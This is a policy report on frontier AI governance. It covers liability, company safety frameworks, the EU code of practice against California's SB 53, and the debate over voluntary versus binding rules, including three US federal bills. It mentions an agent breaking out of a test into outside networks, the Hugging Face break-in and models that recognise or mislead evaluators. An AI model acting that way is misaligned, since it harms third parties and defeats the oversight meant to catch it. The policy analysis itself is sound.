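If a developer tested an agent with open internet access in 2027 and the agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could cite the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, which recommend a strict list of permitted destinations. The developer couldn't easily claim that nobody had foreseen the problem. It might still argue that the practices were voluntary, that few companies followed them, or that the agent would have found another way out.

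Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer could follow a weak industry code and still be negligent.

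A company's own safety framework can also become evidence in a negligence case. Many US courts let a jury hear that a company broke its internal rules but don't treat the breach as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards. SB 53 doesn't make these claims easier. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away the law's liability provisions. Claimants therefore depend on ordinary negligence law.

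### Guidance as a contract term

A government agency can turn guidance into a duty for its suppliers by naming it in a contract. The US Defense Department, for example, has a standard clause that requires contractors handling certain sensitive information to protect it by following a NIST cybersecurity publication. A supplier that breaks such a term may lose the contract, and one that knowingly lies about compliance to get paid may face a fraud claim. An agency buying AI could require a current system card or an outside test in the same way.

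Agreements with regulators work similarly. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed OpenAI to restructure after the two signed a binding agreement. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on Politico. Bonta is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and the agreement may give his office a stronger legal basis than consumer law alone.

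### How companies rewrote their documents

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the EU code and SB 53 side by side, and the code is more precise about thresholds.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | The company describes its own |
| Who gets the documents | Mainly the AI Office | The public, with some reports only to the state |
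| Breaking one's own framework | Possible evidence of a breach of the AI Act | A violation in itself |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act | $1 million per violation |
| Leaving | At any time, but the Act still applies | Not possible, though the company can revise its framework |

For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the EU maximum would be $600 million.

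METR has also written a model framework that developers can copy, with a key showing which passages come from the code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the code. That November, METR added material from SB 53 and a section on risks from internal use. The framework is designed to satisfy both regimes, but METR warns that it doesn't consider the framework state of the art or think that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

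OpenAI sets out its legal duties in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, separately from its wider voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. The legal document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two risks on the EU code's list that are not among the Preparedness Framework's main categories, which are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The law seems to have widened the range of risks that OpenAI addresses in public.

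The separation may also prevent California from enforcing promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, if the governance framework is the one that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow. That would protect OpenAI from a repeat of the February dispute, though the company hasn't given this as its reason for separating the documents.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Legal penalties for breaking voluntary promises can discourage developers from making them. Suppose a hypothetical developer releases five models a year and considers promising 20 days of outside testing for each. It expects to miss the target one time in ten, and each breach would cost $5 million in fines and lawyers' fees. The promise then has an expected cost of $2.5 million a year. If the extra trust it earns is worth only $1 million a year, the developer will drop the promise or weaken it by adding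 "where appropriate".

Some evidence fits this. OpenAI moved its legal commitments into a separate document three months after a watchdog accused it of breaking the law. Meta signed the White House accord, which has no penalties, but refused the EU code, and xAI accepted one of its three chapters. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, although it gave other reasons.

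The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. Companies made vague promises when nobody could enforce them, using qualifiers such as the Seoul pledge's "as appropriate". Most leading Western developers signed the EU code, which is longer and more precise than any earlier pledge, once signing made it easier to comply with a law they had to obey anyway. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, yet it signed the full EU code.

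Nobody seems to have directly measured how enforcement affects companies' commitments. A researcher could compare each company's framework before and after January 2026 and count how many firm commitments became weaker, using developers not covered by California's law as a comparison group. For now, the most likely pattern is that enforcement strengthens the commitments the law requires and discourages companies from promising more.

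### Drafting against the side effect

A law can address vagueness by requiring every framework to include, at a minimum, a measurable threshold, the test for it and the action that follows. A company then can't avoid these commitments by writing less. SB 53 lists topics to describe, so a vague description may satisfy it. The EU code's rule on tiers is better, but METR points out that the code doesn't prescribe the tiers themselves or the safeguards for each. A company could still set its tiers too high.

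A safe harbour, which protects a company from some penalties if it meets stated conditions, addresses the fear of promising more than the law requires. Legislators could waive the fine for departing from such a promise when a company announces the departure within five days and explains it, and keep the fine for companies that conceal one. In the example above, an honest developer would then lose little by promising 20 days. US courts apply a related idea to accidents. A claimant generally can't use repairs made afterwards to prove that the owner had been negligent.

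The EU's AI Office said it would treat new signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out every measure. This leniency makes sense for a security upgrade that takes months, but it needs an end date, or a company could remain in transition indefinitely.

Companies should also have to mark which sentences they accept as binding. METR's key shows that this is practical. The requirement would stop a company from advertising a promise to customers and then calling it an aspiration in court.

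A broad safe harbour may protect a company that follows an outdated code. The AI Office plans to review the EU code at least every two years, but testing methods changed within a single summer. Legislators should therefore let the protection lapse sooner than that unless someone has checked that the code still describes good practice.

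## Should guidance for frontier developers stay voluntary?

The EU and a few US states already have some binding rules for frontier developers, so the argument is now about how much further the law should go. It is mostly about the powers to make a developer test a model, to let outsiders inspect it, and to stop a release. Even people who want all three powers in law generally expect guidance to supply much of the detail.

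### The case for staying voluntary

Testing methods change faster than legislatures pass laws. AISI redesigned its riskiest cyber tests between July and October 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US House of Representatives that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A statute that listed particular tests would probably be out of date before it took effect. But a legislature can require developers to test for named harms before release and leave the methods to an agency, which can revise them more quickly.

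Developers also know their models better than any regulator does. Medical device makers know their products better too, yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may sell them. Expertise helps a company design tests but doesn't remove its financial interest in the results. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) suggests that governments draw on the industry's expertise from the start and keep authority over requirements and important decisions. Regulators face a harder job with frontier models, which, as Rost notes, can recognise a test with up to 80% accuracy. But a model that misleads a government tester can also mislead its developer, so this is a reason to be cautious about everyone's tests.

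Early rules may make mistakes hard to undo. Ball gives the example of thresholds that determine which models a rule covers. Developers later found that reinforcement learning could turn an existing language model into a much stronger "reasoning" model, and many thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. He would instead regulate the company, including models that only its staff use. Weak voluntary practices may also become fixed in law. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest ones stalled, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

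Guidance is easier to extend across borders than law. Chinese and Emirati developers could sign the Seoul pledge alongside American ones without a vote in any parliament. But this depends on governments' goodwill, and Rost notes that both Britain and the US declined to sign even the non-binding statement at the Paris summit of February 2025. Law can also bind foreign developers when it applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's does. Neither approach does much about weights that a foreign developer has already published.

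Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits and reports cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a developer with $50 million in sales but 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Legislators can reduce this burden with revenue thresholds. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, put its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies with revenue below $50 million did not count as frontier developers, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with no products for sale could train a frontier model and fall below both thresholds.

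### The case for binding rules

A developer that waits for outside tests can lose sales to a rival that launches first. In the earlier example of two rivals, those lost sales were most of the cost of waiting. A law that makes both wait removes that loss, but only between developers it covers. The best open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a long delay in one country may lead some customers and attackers to use models from elsewhere.

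Outsiders bear much of the harm. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in the test, and it disclosed the July break-in before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Opponents of new rules can reply that because victims may sue, developers already have a reason to be careful and can remain free to choose their own safeguards. But a company worth $50 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can pay for at most a quarter of it, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the worst outcomes.

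Companies can rewrite their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Governments can also reverse their rules. Rost notes that a January 2025 executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. But statutes are harder to reverse than executive orders, because Congress has to vote to repeal them.

A pledge also doesn't bind companies that never signed it. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation is needed to require independent monitors inside every AI company. Schiff compares not legislating to Congress's failure to regulate social media. Public pressure may reach some non-signatories, as it perhaps did in the US chemical industry, but a developer that sells little to the public would face less of it.

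Members of the public can't enforce a pledge that a company made to a government, though they can still use ordinary laws on deception and negligence. A new statute may not give them any further recourse unless the legislature writes it in. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't let private citizens sue.

### Where the main participants stand

The Cato Institute and AISI are closest to supporting voluntary guidance. Londono, writing for Cato, describes the White House accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. AISI doesn't seek to mandate requirements, but that is little evidence on whether Britain should legislate, which is for ministers and Parliament to decide.

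Under Ball's proposal, developers would accept private oversight in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. This would require a law, but developers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would have to meet a heightened standard of care. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that the rules needed during the transition to advanced AI may not suit the period after it. He expects governance to achieve only "a modicum of order".

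Anthropic's position is harder to pin down because it has made two rather different proposals. In October 2026 it circulated a confidential draft bill to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

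In November, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. The October draft covered only release and use, so extending the government's power to training is a substantial change.

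Microsoft, which did not sign the White House accord, wants government testing to be mandatory before the release of models that define the frontier. It also calls for limits on AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves, with stronger safeguards as the systems become more autonomous and capable. Microsoft can easily afford such tests, though the rule it wants could delay its own products.

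Rost asks whether each arrangement meets six conditions for legitimate authority, which he takes from political theory:

- Legitimacy: the people bound by decisions could accept the reasons for them.
- Accountability: somebody can see what the developer does, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: an outside body can correct or halt the system.
- Non-domination: the people affected can contest decisions.
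- Subsidiarity: authority sits at the lowest level that can use it effectively.
- Resilience: the arrangement survives when one part fails.

Rost rates developers' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six conditions (legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience) and as strained on the other two. AISI fails only on corrigibility, because it can't block a release. The EU's AI Act fails on none, though he rates it as strained on three. These are one person's ratings, and part of his reasoning is out of date. He writes that no institution can make a frontier developer delay or withdraw a model, but a US export-control order made Anthropic do so in June 2026. That order hardly improves the legitimacy rating, since officials acted without a published standard for when they would freeze a model.

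### Mixed designs

One option is to have a few binding rules, supplemented by detailed guidance. The rules might require developers to test for named harms before release, admit an outside evaluator, report serious incidents and stop when the regulator orders it. The guidance would explain how to draw out a model's abilities and how to report uncertainty. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice roughly follow this approach.

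The FDA has a method that could help keep such a core up to date. The maker of an AI medical device can file a plan listing the later changes it may make without a new review. Rost considers this the most impressive innovation in the FDA's system. A frontier developer's plan might allow routine bug fixes but require new tests before the company gives a model another tool or doubles the time it may work unsupervised. But somebody has to predict which changes are harmless, and this is difficult because even a small change can reveal a new ability in a frontier model.

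California has chosen private verifiers under government supervision. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two laws the governor has signed. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits the law covers. Neither law requires developers to build in a "kill switch".

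Private verifiers can recruit specialists faster than a government department can, and Ball wants several of them to compete on cost and method. This system would then depend heavily on the government's willingness to remove a lenient verifier. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, but evaluators would still have an interest in renewing their contracts.

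Guidance can also become law after a trial period. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described the administration's voluntary 30-day review of new models as an important step and argued for a national law (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A more formal version would set a date on which the guidance becomes binding unless an independent review finds it unworkable. The trial would produce evidence, but companies would have a reason to make inconvenient measures look unworkable, because successful ones would become compulsory. Legislators should therefore set the criteria before the trial and have an outsider judge the results.

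Microsoft proposes a related design in which legislation gives regulators powers in advance, to be used in steps. Regulators would first ask for more information, testing and safeguards, and could eventually restrict a developer's access to computing power. This avoids writing law during an emergency, but it requires legislators to trust officials with powers they may not need for years.

### The three federal bills

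Three frontier AI bills were before the US Congress or circulating there in early December 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, which she cosponsored when Obernolte introduced it in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

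| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government |
| Condition for release | The model meets government safety standards | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standard |

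A shortage of staff at the regulator has opposite effects under an approval system and a power to block. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, so delays hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. Under FRONTIER, officials have to identify a danger and act to block the model, so delays let dangerous models through.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating development. Evaluators would test models before a company's own staff could use them, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

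None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, a marked change from the summer. The July version of FRONTIER would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Conservatives also objected, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called the idea a "non-starter". Jacobs now describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

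Timing is a serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Even if the next Congress passed the act in its first month, most of it would not apply until the middle of 2028. Ball estimated in 2025 that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, it would become roughly 30 times cheaper in 18 months, and developers well below the frontier could then afford capabilities that only the leaders have now. For most of those 18 months, developers would work under state laws, the EU's rules and voluntary guidance.

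### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could establish. A government could check whether paid verifiers are more lenient by having its own team test the same models and comparing the findings. Researchers could also measure compliance costs as a share of revenue, and track any change in where companies first release their models since EU enforcement began in August 2026. Voluntary commitments may score so badly in Rost's comparison because they are voluntary, or because very capable models are hard for anyone to oversee. He acknowledges that he can't tell which from his six cases. The EU's experience enforcing binding rules on frontier developers should help answer this.

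Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose both sides agree that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that a three-month delay to add safeguards would cost its users $500 million in lost benefits. The expected toll is one death, but people can reasonably differ over whether to wait. They may also give a small chance of disaster more weight than they would give one certain death. Anthropic's draft would probably allow the release, because the harm is unlikely and not clearly imminent, while officials under an approval system could refuse it.

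People also disagree about who they least want to have power. Supporters of private governance worry about a government that can stop any model it dislikes, and June's export-control order gives them some reason to worry. Supporters of binding rules worry more about companies that can expose millions of people to a risk without asking anyone. Someone who cares only about results could accept self-regulation if it kept people safe. It would still fail Rost's standard of legitimacy, because the public never authorised the companies to decide how much risk other people should bear.
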